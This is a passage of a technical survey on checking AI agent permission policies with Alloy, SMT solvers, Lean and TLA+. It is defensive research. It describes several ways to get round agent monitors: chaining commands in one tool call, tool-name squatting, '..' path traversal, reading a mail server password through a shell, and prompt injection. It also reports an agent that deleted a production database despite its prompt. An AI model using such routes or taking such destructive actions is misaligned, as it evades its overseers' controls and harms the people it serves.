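Rules in different tiers can also conflict. The most cautious blocklist that Doshi and colleagues suggest forbids `send_email` after `list_events`, so that no private details reach an email. But if an agent lists the events to find a conflict and then moves a meeting, the mustlist requires it to email the attendees, which the blocklist forbids. A `run` command for a trace with those three calls in that order would find none. Their more flexible alternative is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

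The Alloy model represents the steps of a session, the tools, and the messages between them, each with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The predicate `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool that should not receive it. Steps such as a user's confirmation can make a flow acceptable if they happen at the right point.

Without the policies, the Analyzer quickly found traces in which private data leaked into an external email. With the policies, it found no violation, and the agent could still do useful work. Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations "cannot occur with the given tools". This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because the search covered only traces up to some bound. They don't state the bound, the scope or the solving time, and the paper neither includes the full model nor links to it, so readers can't repeat the check.

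The missing bound matters little for the leak, which needs only two calls, one to list the events and one to send the email. It matters more for the clean result. If the calendar lost its labels when the agent wrote to it, the agent could list the events, copy a private detail into a shared event, list the events again and email the detail, now unlabeled, to a colleague. That takes four calls, so a search limited to three would miss it.

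Doshi and colleagues present the model as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. They had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

### Human approval before an agent acts

Another Alloy model from 2026 covers a protocol, developed by the company EMILIA Protocol, under which an AI agent can't take an irreversible action without a person's signed approval. The company's *We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (2026) reports that the model has 35 facts and 15 assertions. Three of the assertions failed during development and revealed gaps in the protocol, though the company doesn't say what they were.

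The company reruns its Alloy checks whenever someone changes the code. These checks and others in TLA+, another specification language, together take less than five minutes at the standard scope. A nightly run covers larger scopes. The company describes the standard scope only as small numbers of people, approvals and other objects.

It fixed the three gaps by adding facts that keep the assertions true. These facts repair the system only if the software enforces them. Otherwise, adding them is as useless as adding the bundle policy's assertion as a fact.

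A second model covers actions that need several approvals. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a working draft by Iman Schrock on the site of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists the properties that passed. Two of these are that nobody approves their own request and that no person or signing key fills two of the required approval slots. A violation of the second property would involve one person or key and two slots, so even a small scope should reveal it. The draft doesn't give the scope used.

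Other researchers have checked agent protocols with TLA+ instead of Alloy. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) used TLA+ to search for counterexamples of up to 12 operations. *SentinelAgent* (2026) reports that six properties of delegation chains held in all 2,744,789 states of its largest model.

### One approval used twice

In the forum post *Alloy caught what we missed!*, the developer of Grace Commons, a library of software patterns, describes a design error in more detail. In the design, administrators grant and revoke permissions, and each grant or revocation needs an attestation, a signed statement that authorizes it. After refining the written description for several days, the developer modeled the design in Alloy. The Analyzer found a counterexample in which one attestation backed both a grant and a revocation.

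This could happen if a grant fails halfway and the software retries it and attaches the same attestation to a second grant. It could also happen if someone revokes a grant and the software reuses the grant's attestation for the revocation, treating it as proof of the administrator's involvement. In both cases, an auditor checking who authorized an action may find a signature for a different action.

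The manual reviewers had considered reuse and dismissed it, because each attestation contained a number that the software would accept only once. But the design's rules didn't require that number. It was part of the developer's own data format, so another company could have followed every rule with a different format and still had the flaw.

The developer first added a rule, as an Alloy fact, that no attestation may be used twice. The counterexample disappeared, but this is weak evidence because Alloy assumes that facts hold. A later version of the model provides better evidence. It starts from any valid state and checks that one or two steps lead only to valid states, which shows that the single-use number preserves the rule. This inductive check covers sessions of any length, but only for numbers of objects within the scope, which the post doesn't give.

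The developer also keeps a faulty copy of the model that lacks the rule, and the automated tests must reject it. This takes little effort and guards against checks that pass for the wrong reason. If a later edit accidentally excluded every grant from the model, the faulty copy would pass too, and the tests would report it.

An AI system drafted the Alloy models, and the developer, who doesn't claim to be an Alloy expert, compared each result with the written description. A forum reader still found a weakness in one fact, which repeated a constraint from a declaration and was supposed to catch future mistakes. If someone later weakened the declaration, the fact would keep the old constraint in force and hide the change. The developer replaced the fact with an assertion, which would fail in that case.

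### Web access policies in 2004

Much earlier, in 2004, Hughes and Bultan translated policies from XACML, a standard language for access rules, into Alloy in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies*. An XACML policy maps each request to one of four results: permit, deny, not applicable, or error. Companies can combine many policies into one and choose, for example, whether a permit overrides a deny.

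Hughes and Bultan's program reduces any combined policy to three sets: the requests it permits, the requests it denies and the requests that cause an error. To test whether the combined policy still denies everything that one of its parts denied, the Alloy Analyzer checks whether the combined policy's set of denied requests contains that part's set.

The example is an election with two policies. One lets people vote if they are at least 18 and have not voted yet, and the other lets people see the current results. The combined policy permits a request if either policy does and neither causes an error. The Analyzer almost immediately found a request in which a 17-year-old who had already voted asked both to vote and to see the results. The second policy permitted the request because it included seeing the results, and this overrode the first policy's denial. The search allowed ten data values,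 such as numbers and words, and at most two of everything else.

Each policy is correct on its own. The error arises because XACML lets one request contain several actions, which the policy writers could easily overlook. A coding agent can create the same situation by joining two commands in a single tool call. If the monitor allows the call because it recognizes the harmless command, the other one runs as well.

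Hughes and Bultan also timed a larger policy, an example about medical records from the XACML specification. They compared it with a part of itself, on a 1 GHz computer:

| Check | 1 value per domain | 2 values | 3 values | 4 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the whole policy covers the part | 10.0 s | 21.7 s | 35.5 s | 63.6 s |
| Refuting that the part covers the whole | 12.2 s | 42.0 s | too large | too large |

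The Analyzer failed beyond these sizes. This limit did not affect the refutation, because one value per domain was enough for a counterexample. For the other comparison, the result covers only four values per domain. Alloy's engine has changed completely since then, so the times are a poor guide to today's limits.

Some XACML rules call functions that Alloy can't compute, such as matching a pattern against a document. Hughes and Bultan let these functions return any answer, as long as equal inputs give equal outputs. The Analyzer may find a counterexample that depends on a match that can never occur, so a person has to compare it with the original policy. Someone modeling an agent's rules about file paths or shell commands could likewise treat pattern matching as unknown and accept some false alarms, or list the relevant matches by hand and risk missing one.

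### A firewall repair with a side effect

All these checks require someone to state the right property. Margrave, a tool that uses Alloy's engine Kodkod but has its own policy language, also offers change-impact analysis, which lists the situations where two versions of a policy differ. The administrator doesn't have to state a property in advance, only to recognize whether each difference is intended.

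*Margrave* (Nelson, 2010) illustrates this with a small company that has two firewalls in a row. The inner one protects the staff's computers and the outer one faces the internet. Only the manager may browse the web, so the outer firewall has a rule that accepts web traffic from the manager's computer. The manager calls the administrator because email works but browsing doesn't.

Margrave traces the problem to an interaction between the firewalls. The inner firewall replaces the sender's address on every outgoing packet with one shared address. When a packet from the manager reaches the outer firewall, it no longer matches the rule, so the outer firewall blocks it.

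The obvious repair, changing the outer rule to accept the shared address, would let every computer in the office browse the web, not just the manager's, because all their web traffic carries that address. The administrator discovers this before installing the repair by using Margrave to list all the packets whose treatment would change. A test of whether the manager could browse would have passed without revealing the problem.

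A better repair is to put the rules for who may browse on the inner firewall, because traffic still has its original addresses there. The outer firewall can then accept all web traffic from the shared address. When the administrator compares the versions again, there are no unintended differences.

Agents that share a gateway can run into the same problem. If the gateway forwards every agent's calls from a single account, a server behind it can't distinguish one agent's calls from another's. A rule on that server meant to give one agent access to the payroll would give every agent that access. The rule has to be enforced at the gateway, where calls can still be matched to agents.

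### A comparison that depends on another program

Differences between two policies can also reveal what a new version assumes about the rest of the system. *Margrave* (Dougherty, Fisler and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of software that manages reviews for a scientific conference. The old policy lets reviewers review any paper, and later read the scores of papers they have reviewed, as long as they have no conflict of interest with the paper. The new policy, which doesn't mention conflicts, lets them review only papers assigned to them and read the scores of any paper they have reviewed.

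Margrave finds three differences:

- Reviewers without a conflict can no longer review papers that nobody assigned to them.
- Reviewers with a conflict can now review a paper if someone assigns it to them.
- Reviewers with a conflict can now read the scores of a paper they have reviewed.

The first difference is intended. The second is harmless if the people or programs that assign papers never choose a reviewer with a conflict, which someone can now check separately. The third is harmless under the same condition, unless a conflict arises after the reviewer submits the review.

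Suppose a company changes its agent policy from "no external emails about confidential projects" to "external emails only from the press agent". Comparing the two rules would show that the press agent may now send external emails about confidential projects. The new rule is safe only if something else keeps confidential material away from that agent.

### Speed on real rules

Nelson measured Margrave's performance on the policy of Continue, a publicly available conference manager, and on the firewall of a real company. The conference policy has 86 rules in 25 smaller policies, and the firewall has 1,108 rules for six network connections. The times come from an ordinary desktop computer of that period and exclude loading the policies.

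| Policy | Question | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conference manager | Does a simple property hold? | 0.03 s |
| Conference manager | How does an altered copy differ? | 0.08 s |
| Company firewall | Which rules can never take effect? | 4.7 min |
| Company firewall | Which earlier rules override those? | 114 min |
| Company firewall | What are the first differences in an altered copy? | 1.3 s |

The conference times depend on an optimization called tupling. If a question is only about whether certain objects exist, Margrave can merge them into a single object with all of their properties, so a scope of one is enough. Without tupling, answering the same questions took about three and a half times as long. For many other questions, Margrave computes a sufficient scope using the theorem about counting terms.

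Of the 1,108 firewall rules, 900 could never take effect, because earlier rules covered every packet they applied to. Most were redundant, but for 274, an earlier rule with the opposite decision covered at least some of the packets. An administrator who read only the later rule would believe that the firewall blocked traffic that it accepted, or the reverse.

An agent's permission list could also easily accumulate rules that can never take effect, especially if users add a rule each time they answer a prompt. Checking for such rules doesn't require knowing what the policy is for, so a company could automatically check every rule.

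Nelson also used Margrave on a problem from a help forum. An administrator wanted two separate office networks, each with its own connection to the internet, but one half of one network couldn't reach the other half. Margrave found that the router sent all of that network's packets to the internet, including those meant for the other half. Adding the word `default` to two lines of the configuration fixed this. Margrave also found that the other network's internet connection couldn't work because of an inconsistent address. It answered each query in less than a tenth of a second.

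Specialized tools can be much faster than general model finders. According to Nelson, a firewall analyzer called Fireman was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Margrave on checks both could do, but it didn't handle address changes like the one in the manager's case. A specialized program may also be a better choice for a company whose agent rules are simple lists of allowed and forbidden calls.

### Android apps and borrowed names

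Phones are the closest precedent for agents with tools from many sources. An Android phone runs apps from developers who don't know one another, and permissions control how the apps use each other's services. *Detection of Design Flaws in the Android Permission Protocol through Bounded Verification* (Bagheri and colleagues, 2015) models this system in Alloy. The team included Eunsuk Kang, who later worked on the calendar agent, and Daniel Jackson, who designed Alloy.

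Each Android permission has a name and a protection level. Every app that asks for a "normal" permission gets it. A "dangerous" one requires the user's approval, and a "signature" one is only for apps from the same developer as the app that defined it. Apps can also define their own permissions to protect their services. A navigation app, for example, could define one for its map searches, since another app could use the search history to work out where the user travels.

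The flaw is in how a service refers to the permission that protects it. The service stores only the permission's name, and the phone never compares the protection level when another app calls. The phone also ignores a new permission if one with the same name already exists. In the Alloy model, these two rules allow the following attack:

1. A malicious app defines a permission with the name that the navigation app uses, but at the normal level. The phone installs the malicious app and gives it the permission.
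2. The user installs the navigation app, which defines the same name at the dangerous level. The phone ignores this definition because the name is taken.
3. The malicious app calls the map search. It has a permission with the right name, so the phone allows the call.

The user has never approved access to anything dangerous. The attack works only if the malicious app is installed first, so a tester who installed the apps in the other order would miss it. It needs only two apps, two permissions with the same name and three operations, so it easily fits in a small scope.

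Bagheri and colleagues based the model on Google's documentation, which didn't cover, for instance, what happens to a permission that other apps already have when the user removes the app that defined it. The researchers left such points unspecified in the model so that the Analyzer would check every possibility. This avoids missing an attack because of a wrong guess, but some of the resulting counterexamples may be impossible on a real phone. The researchers therefore tried the attack on actual apps under several versions of Android. It worked, and many popular apps were vulnerable.

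An agent policy that identifies tools only by name could have the same weakness. Suppose a user has approved `search_files` from a trusted server, and another server later offers a tool with that name. If the monitor compares only names, the approval covers both tools. An Alloy model would reveal this only if it represented a tool's name and its server separately. The problem can't appear in the bundle policy, where each tool is a single atom.

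Android apps that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) studied how permissions leak from one app to another, letting an app benefit from a permission it never received. This resembles the case of the two agents that passed a confidential file through a shared note.

### Measurements on agents in use

These results are good evidence that model finding catches real errors in permission rules, including errors that careful people had missed, but much weaker evidence about how often agent policies contain such errors. The studies of agents concern designs, and none reports checking a collection of policies that companies use. In December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*, a review of MCP's security, described formal verification in this area as "largely open". Doshi and colleagues plan to test their method on a broader set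 of real tools and measure how many risky interactions it covers.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) comes closer to such a measurement, though it doesn't use Alloy. It examines skills, add-ons that users install to give a coding agent new abilities. An agent with several skills can use all their abilities in one session, just as an agent in the bundle policy has the grants of all its bundles. The study records which of eight abilities each skill has, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defines ten forbidden combinations of abilities. It counts a skill as safe if the skill has none of these combinations by itself, then examines what happens when users install several.

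Eight abilities give 256 possible sets, so a short program can check them all. A forbidden pair of abilities never requires more than two skills. Model finding becomes useful when the rules depend on factors beyond the list of abilities, such as data labels, exceptions, delegation or the order of calls.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations of agent permissions examine both what agents did and which unauthorized effects remain possible. Alloy can check for the possible effects, which observation can miss because an agent that never leaked a file during a test may still have permission to do so. A useful study would collect several hundred policies from companies, enter each in Alloy at its exact size, and count how many allow a forbidden combination. It could then try each counterexample on the actual monitor, as Bagheri and colleagues did with Android apps, to learn how many are real.

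## SMT solvers and proof assistants on the same policies

SMT solvers and proof assistants can check a permission policy without a scope. An SMT solver can treat a file path or an amount of money as an unknown with no fixed list of values, and a proof assistant can verify an argument about sessions of any length. In exchange, most SMT-based policy tools consider only one request at a time, and a proof assistant needs a person or a program to find the proof. (Portus, the alternative engine for Alloy, also uses an SMT solver, but only to search within a scope.)

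### Strings and addresses in Zelkova

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool AWS uses to analyze its customers' access policies. Zelkova represents a request with variables for the requester, the action and the resource, each of which can be any string. It translates a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows, with denials overriding permissions.

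Zelkova compares two policies by using the solver to search for a request that one allows and the other does not. In an example about a course folder, a narrow policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A broad policy lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that the broad policy allows every request that the narrow one does. It also finds requests that only the broad policy allows, such as a stranger reading the class roster or the answers.

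Zelkova translates wildcards into conditions on strings. The pattern `cs2*/Exam*`, for example, matches strings that start with "cs2" and contain "/Exam". For `ab*bc`, Zelkova explicitly excludes the string "abc", which starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" but doesn't match because the two parts would have to share a letter. For patterns with more than two `*` wildcards, it uses regular expressions, which keep the parts in order. It represents internet addresses as sequences of bits, so it can check a rule about a range of addresses by comparing only the leading bits.

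Hughes and Bultan's Alloy translation of web access policies treated pattern matching as unknown and limited the number of data values. Backes and colleagues call such bounded analysis unsound because it can miss a violation outside the bound. The problem that their SMT-based tool, Zelkova, solves is PSPACE-complete because of the wildcards in policies, but Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds. AWS runs it many millions of times a day.

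Exact string matching would also help with agents that read files. Suppose a rule allows every path that matches `reports/*`. The path `reports/../payroll.csv` matches, but many file systems treat `..` as the parent folder, so the agent would get the payroll file. A solver can find this path if the policy's author asks whether the rule allows any path containing `..`. The problem could not show up in the bundle policy, because its resources have no paths.

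### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar, AWS's newer policy language, limits what a policy can express so that a solver can decide questions about it. Emina Torlak, who developed Kodkod, is one of Cedar's designers. A rule can refer to attributes, such as a document's owner, and can test whether one object is inside another, such as a user in a team or a file in a folder (Cutler, Disselkoen et al., *Cedar*, 2024).

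Cedar's symbolic compiler, which translates policies for the solver, treats the request and the company's data as unknowns. For instance, one unknown function gives each document's attributes, and another gives all the teams a user belongs to, directly or through other teams. The compiler doesn't limit the number of users or documents. It keeps strings as strings and gives whole numbers 64 bits, compared with four by default in Alloy.

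When teams can contain other teams, the solver could return a false counterexample in which team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A, unless further constraints exclude it. A rule that no team is inside itself would do so, but adding rules about every team makes the problem undecidable, and the solver may time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues' compiler instead adds the necessary constraints only for the few objects each policy refers to, such as the user, the document and the document's team of readers. They prove that with these constraints the solver finds a difference between two policies exactly when there is one.

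Cedar's compiler automatically does something similar to counting terms to find a sufficient scope in Alloy. Its method also works for folders nested to any depth, which term counting does not cover. A Cedar rule can test whether a file is somewhere inside a folder, but it can't refer to the unnamed folders in between.

Cedar has no general loops, no side effects and no memory of earlier requests. The grammar Cutler and colleagues give has no way to say "for every user" or "there is a user", multiply two unknown numbers, or join two strings. Translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average on their example policies.

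According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the compiler can prove, among other properties, that two sets of policies are equivalent, meaning that they authorize the same requests whatever the company's data. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do list app has one rule that lets every user create lists and see their own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. A developer merges them into a single rule, and the solver finds that interns can no longer see their own lists, which the developer had not intended.

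The bundle policy does not fit this kind of analysis directly, because its violation consists of two requests by the same agent. An administrator can rewrite it with a group, here called Readers:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Read",
        resource in Label::"Confidential")
unless { principal in Group::"Readers" };

forbid (principal in Group::"Readers",
        action == Action::"Send",
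        resource in Label::"External");
```

Only members of Readers can read confidential resources, and no member can send data externally, whatever their bundles permit. So no agent can do both at once, however many agents and bundles there are. Each rule concerns a single request, so the solver can check that later edits preserve it. But the rules don't take earlier requests into account, so if someone removes an agent from Readers after it has read a confidential file, the agent can send the contents out.

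### Cedar and agents' tool calls

On 3 March 2026, AWS made Cedar policies for agents generally available in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Security teams can change the policies at the service's gateway without editing the agent's code.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the service uses Cedar before and during a session. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The service generates a list of valid tools and inputs from the tools' MCP descriptions and rejects rules that don't fit it. A solver then looks for signs of a mistake:

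- **A rule that allows nothing.** A refund rule requires the customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- **A rule that allows everything.** A discount rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.
- **A permission that never takes effect.** One rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers.

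The solver also compares versions of a policy. In one example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200. The edit makes the policy more permissive, although it looks stricter because it adds a condition. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

During a session, if the policy would always deny a tool, the gateway leaves it out of the agent's list, so the model can't waste attempts on it.

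An example in the service's documentation shows why exact numbers are useful. AWS describes the policy as allowing only a user named John to process refunds, up to and including $500, but the Cedar rule requires `context.input.amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. Tests with $100 and $900 would miss the error. A solver comparing the rule with a version that uses `<=` would return 500, the amount on which the two differ.

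Cedar keeps no state, so it can't count an agent's emails. Enforcing a limit of 20 per session would require another program to keep the count and include it in each request. The solver could then verify that the policy blocks every request with a count of 20 or more, but not that the program counts correctly.

### A solver that checks each call

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use an SMT solver to check tool calls while the agent is running. They write the policy as logical constraints. When the agent proposes a tool call, a second language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call, such as the time of a booking. The solver, Z3, then determines whether the facts, the constraints and permission for the call can all be true together. If not, the program blocks the call and gives the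 agent the unsatisfiable core as an explanation. The agent may revise its plan up to three times.

They tested this on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a policy of 1,242 words. They ran each task four times, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4o extracting the facts. The checker reduced the share of data-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. Overall success rose slightly and became more consistent. Requiring the agent to succeed in all four runs instead of one lowered the success rate by 26% with the checker and 40% without it.

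Translating the policy caused most of the difficulty. A language model working alone produced code with syntax errors and undefined symbols. When allowed to repair the errors, it produced 50 to 60 valid lines but omitted many rules. AWS's automated reasoning tool produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover 95% of the policy, but many rules were still too weak. One allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later cancellations. Winston and colleagues had to revise the result by hand.

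The weak cancellation rule let late cancellations through because the program allows any call whose permission is consistent with the rules, including calls the rules don't mention. The program could instead ask whether the rules imply permission, by checking that the facts and constraints contradict a refusal. A late cancellation would then be refused, since no rule implies that it is permitted. The first test allows by default and the second denies by default, a difference that resembles the one between `run` and `check` in Alloy. The stricter test would block some legitimate calls when rules are missing, but a person would notice those omissions more easily.

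### SMT and sequences of calls

A solver can also check several calls together. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to look for disagreements between two descriptions of how an agent should use its tools, which can include rules such as checking the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to an order. The translation copies the rules for each step, up to a fixed number of steps. If the shortest disagreement needs more steps than that, the solver can't find it, just as Alloy misses a leak that needs more steps than the chosen limit.

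*Soteria* (2026) instead verifies an agent's plan before any tool runs. It uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check that every call in the plan has valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible execution follows the policy. When a plan contains smaller plans, Dafny relies on a contract for each one that states what must be true before it starts and what will be true afterwards. The result applies only to the plan that Dafny checked, so an agent needs a new plan before it can depart from that one.

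### LeanGuard: a proof about the monitor

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a monitor written in Lean can run the same code that the proofs are about. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *LEANGUARD*. Its rules can refer to the past, much as Alloy formulas can with `once` and `historically`. For instance, a rule can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it, or that the customer confirmed the exact change. The monitor denies a call if no rule permits it, or if information that a rule needs is missing or malformed.

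Sankar and colleagues prove, for histories of every length, that the monitor allows a call exactly when the call and the history satisfy the policy's logical meaning and no rule produces an error. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so sessions require no further proofs.

This theorem concerns whether the monitor follows the policy, but a monitor could follow the original bundle policy and still let an agent leak the payroll. Ruling that out would require proving a further theorem, that no agent can both read confidential data and send data externally. Alloy checks this second kind of property, so the two methods complement each other.

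The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A language model drafted the policies for the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and people corrected them, producing 45 rules. Agents made at least 33 calls that broke these rules and changed data when they ran without the monitor, and none when they ran with it, as the theorem implies. Task success was 72.7% without the monitor, 70.9% when the monitor explained its denials, and 68.9% when it didn't.

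On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the monitor reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the policy did not allow agents to change anything. Telecom is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely need changes. The success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

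Lean can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues later tried this on 252 recorded denials caused by a wrong value in a call. For 88 of them, Lean found an edit and proved that the policy allows the edited call, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the edits, so the test doesn't show how much they would help.

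### Agenra: permissions that run out

Some permissions allow only a limited number of uses. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that broadening such a permission can block work that used to succeed.

Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, in that order on its list of permissions. For each call, the monitor goes down the list and uses the first permission that matches and has uses left. This is called first-fit allocation. Now an administrator widens the B permission to cover either file:

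| Call | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Uses the A permission | Uses the widened permission |
| Delete B | Uses the B permission | Blocked, because only the A permission is left |

A test that deletes B and then A still succeeds, so it would not reveal the problem, and neither would testing each call separately. The agent can also now delete A twice if someone restores it in between, which the administrator may not want.

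A more sophisticated monitor couldn't avoid all such cases. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each allows one use. If the agent begins with A, the monitor has to choose a permission before it receives the next request, which could be B or C, so either choice can be wrong.

Agenra therefore checks changes to a policy in advance. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls that the old policy allows is still allowed, with a certificate called a simulation. A simulation pairs the counters of used permissions under the old policy with those under the new one. Lean checks two conditions:

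1. The pair in which nothing has been used yet is included.
2. For every included pair, if the old policy allows a call, the new one also allows it, and the updated counters form another included pair.

By induction, the new policy allows every sequence, of any length, that the old one did. The simulation is an inductive invariant that covers both policies. No simulation exists for the widened permission, because after the agent deletes A, the old policy allows it to delete B and the new one does not, so the second condition fails.

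Common changes have ready-made certificates. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping neighboring permissions that never match the same call never blocks a sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. For other changes with finite quotas, a Python program generates a candidate simulation and Lean checks it, so an error in the candidate can't produce a false certificate. The proof also covers text that the rules don't inspect, such as the body of an email, without listing possible texts. It assumes that calls run one at a time and that outside services respond identically under both policies.

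Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 changes that they wrote themselves, of which 21 preserved every old sequence and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21, using ready-made certificates for 16 and proposed simulations for five, and certified none of the 30. Because the researchers designed the changes, the perfect score on the 21 doesn't show how often Agenra would succeed in practice. A valid change can lack a certificate, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The researchers also certified a real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised a free-message quota from five to ten.

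A certificate also doesn't show that the new policy is safe. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every old sequence but lets the agent delete A twice.

When no certificate applies, Agenra searches all sequences up to a chosen length, using the same Lean functions as the monitor. It looks for both forbidden actions and useful ones, much as an Alloy author pairs a `check` with a `run`. In one example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to one person, once. Searches of up to five events found no violation but also no completed delivery, so Agenra reported the result as vacuous. A search of up to six events found a delivery and still no violation. With the sending quota raised to two, a search of up to eight events found a second delivery.

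This search grows quickly, like Alloy's. Six events required about 67,000 states and 0.8 seconds, while eight required 12 million states and over two and a half minutes. Checking a certificate typically took about a tenth of a second.

### Proof assistants for Alloy models

Dynamite connects Alloy to the proof assistant PVS, so someone who already has an Alloy model can prove a property without a scope and without rewriting the model in Lean. Before the user tries to prove an intermediate claim, the Alloy Analyzer can search for a small counterexample to it. Dynamite also uses unsatisfiable cores to remove assumptions that the proof probably doesn't need.

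Kelloy translates Alloy into the logic of the KeY prover, which proves some properties automatically and others with a person's help. Kelloy allows infinite sets, so its results can differ from Alloy's. For example, the supervision rules left Alloy's finite instances without any agents, but the unsafe combination of bundles becomes possible again under the same rules when sets can be infinite.

### TLA+ and agent protocols

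TLA+ describes a system by its initial states and possible steps, so it suits protocols in which agents exchange messages and delegate tasks. Its usual checker, TLC, checks every reachable state, but only for a fixed number of agents and other objects, a limit similar to Alloy's scope.

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used TLC to check five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A (Agent-to-Agent), against 11 security principles. They found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations. They also modeled five ways of connecting protocols, and 20 of 21 further properties failed. For example, an action that requires the user's consent under one protocol can proceed without it if a bridge sends the action through a protocol that doesn't require consent. As with the bundles, connecting protocols that are each safe can produce an unsafe system.

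Zheng and Zhang distinguish requirements in a protocol's own specification from requirements they added, and violating an added requirement is not necessarily a mistake in the protocol. A2A, for example, sets no rule about the scope of delegation. Their added rule lets an agent delegate only abilities from its original grant, so an agent that passes on something it legitimately received breaks the rule even if nobody in the chain gains power over the first agent.

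The models contain only two or three agents and two abilities, so a property that passed could still fail in a larger system. Zheng and Zhang also built a tool that replays counterexamples on real software, which helps distinguish faults in a protocol from faults in the model.

### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method can establish about the main kinds of property. "SMT solver" means tools that encode requests or steps directly, such as Cedar's compiler.

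| Property | Alloy | SMT solver | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Complete at a company's exact size | Complete for any number of users and resources in Cedar | Complete, but often more work than necessary |
| String pattern | Labels or listed matches have to stand in for the text | Exact | Exact, if the author defines matching |
| Numeric limit | Exact within the chosen number of bits, or with ranges in place of numbers | Exact for 64-bit numbers in Cedar | Exact for numbers of any size |
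| Relation among many objects | Finds small violations; a pass is conclusive at a calculated bound | Conclusive if the author can reduce it to single requests; otherwise the answer may be "unknown" | Any number of objects, given a proof |
| Delegation chain | Up to the scope, or any length by checking one delegation | Nested groups of any depth; other chains need an argument about one delegation | Any length, by induction |
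| Call sequence | Up to the chosen number of steps, or any length with an invariant | Up to a fixed number of steps, or every execution of a given plan | Any length, by induction |

Alloy is still the better tool to start with when the rules are changing and the danger comes from how agents, bundles, labels and delegations combine. An Alloy model can leave out paths, message formats and the company's data. Unlike a failed proof, a failed check returns a small example that shows which rule is missing. Once Alloy has revealed the problem with two bundles, the administrator can write the repair in Cedar and use its solver to check the actual limits and groups.

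An SMT solver is the better starting point for a policy made up mostly of path patterns and spending limits, because an Alloy model would leave out the details most likely to be wrong. If permissions run out after a few uses, Alloy can quickly find a short sequence of tool calls that a policy change would block. A simulation proof can then establish that the corrected version blocks no sequence that was previously allowed.

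## The distance between the checked model and the running agent

Whichever method an administrator chooses, she verifies a description of the rules, not the software the agent runs on. In the repaired bundle policy, no agent can both read a confidential resource and send to an external one. This result holds for the company's agents only if every effect passes through the reference monitor, the labels are correct, the tools do only what they declare, and the Alloy model matches the deployed rules.

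### Why the result needs no trust in the language model

The bundle policy doesn't describe the language model's goals, training or prompt. The Analyzer lets the agent attempt any call, so the result applies whether the agent obeys a malicious web page or makes a mistake.

Wei and Xiong make the same assumption and compare the agent to a talented employee who might be corrupt. They prove that text the agent reads can influence which permitted actions it takes but can't make other actions permitted. Suppose a user lets the agent send a summary only to Alice, and a document it reads contains an instruction to copy Bob. The monitor blocks the tool call that would send the summary to Bob. If the user had approved both recipients, the document could make the agent choose Bob.

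Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although the agent's system prompt prohibited destructive operations. An Alloy author should therefore never enter a prompt's instructions as facts.

### Effects that bypass the monitor

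Suppose the monitor checks every call to the email tool, but the agent also has a shell and can read a file containing the mail server's password. The agent can then send email without using the email tool. The Alloy model would not reveal this, because `may` contains only the calls that the monitor checks.

One remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a separate program holds the credentials, checks the user's approval and carries out the operation itself. Other systems enforce rules at a lower level. For example, ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound confines the processes that run MCP servers. These systems catch effects that a check on tool calls would miss, but someone has to translate the policy into rules about web requests or processes. A company can also compare the mail server's log with the monitor's. Any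 message that appears only in the mail server's log bypassed the monitor.

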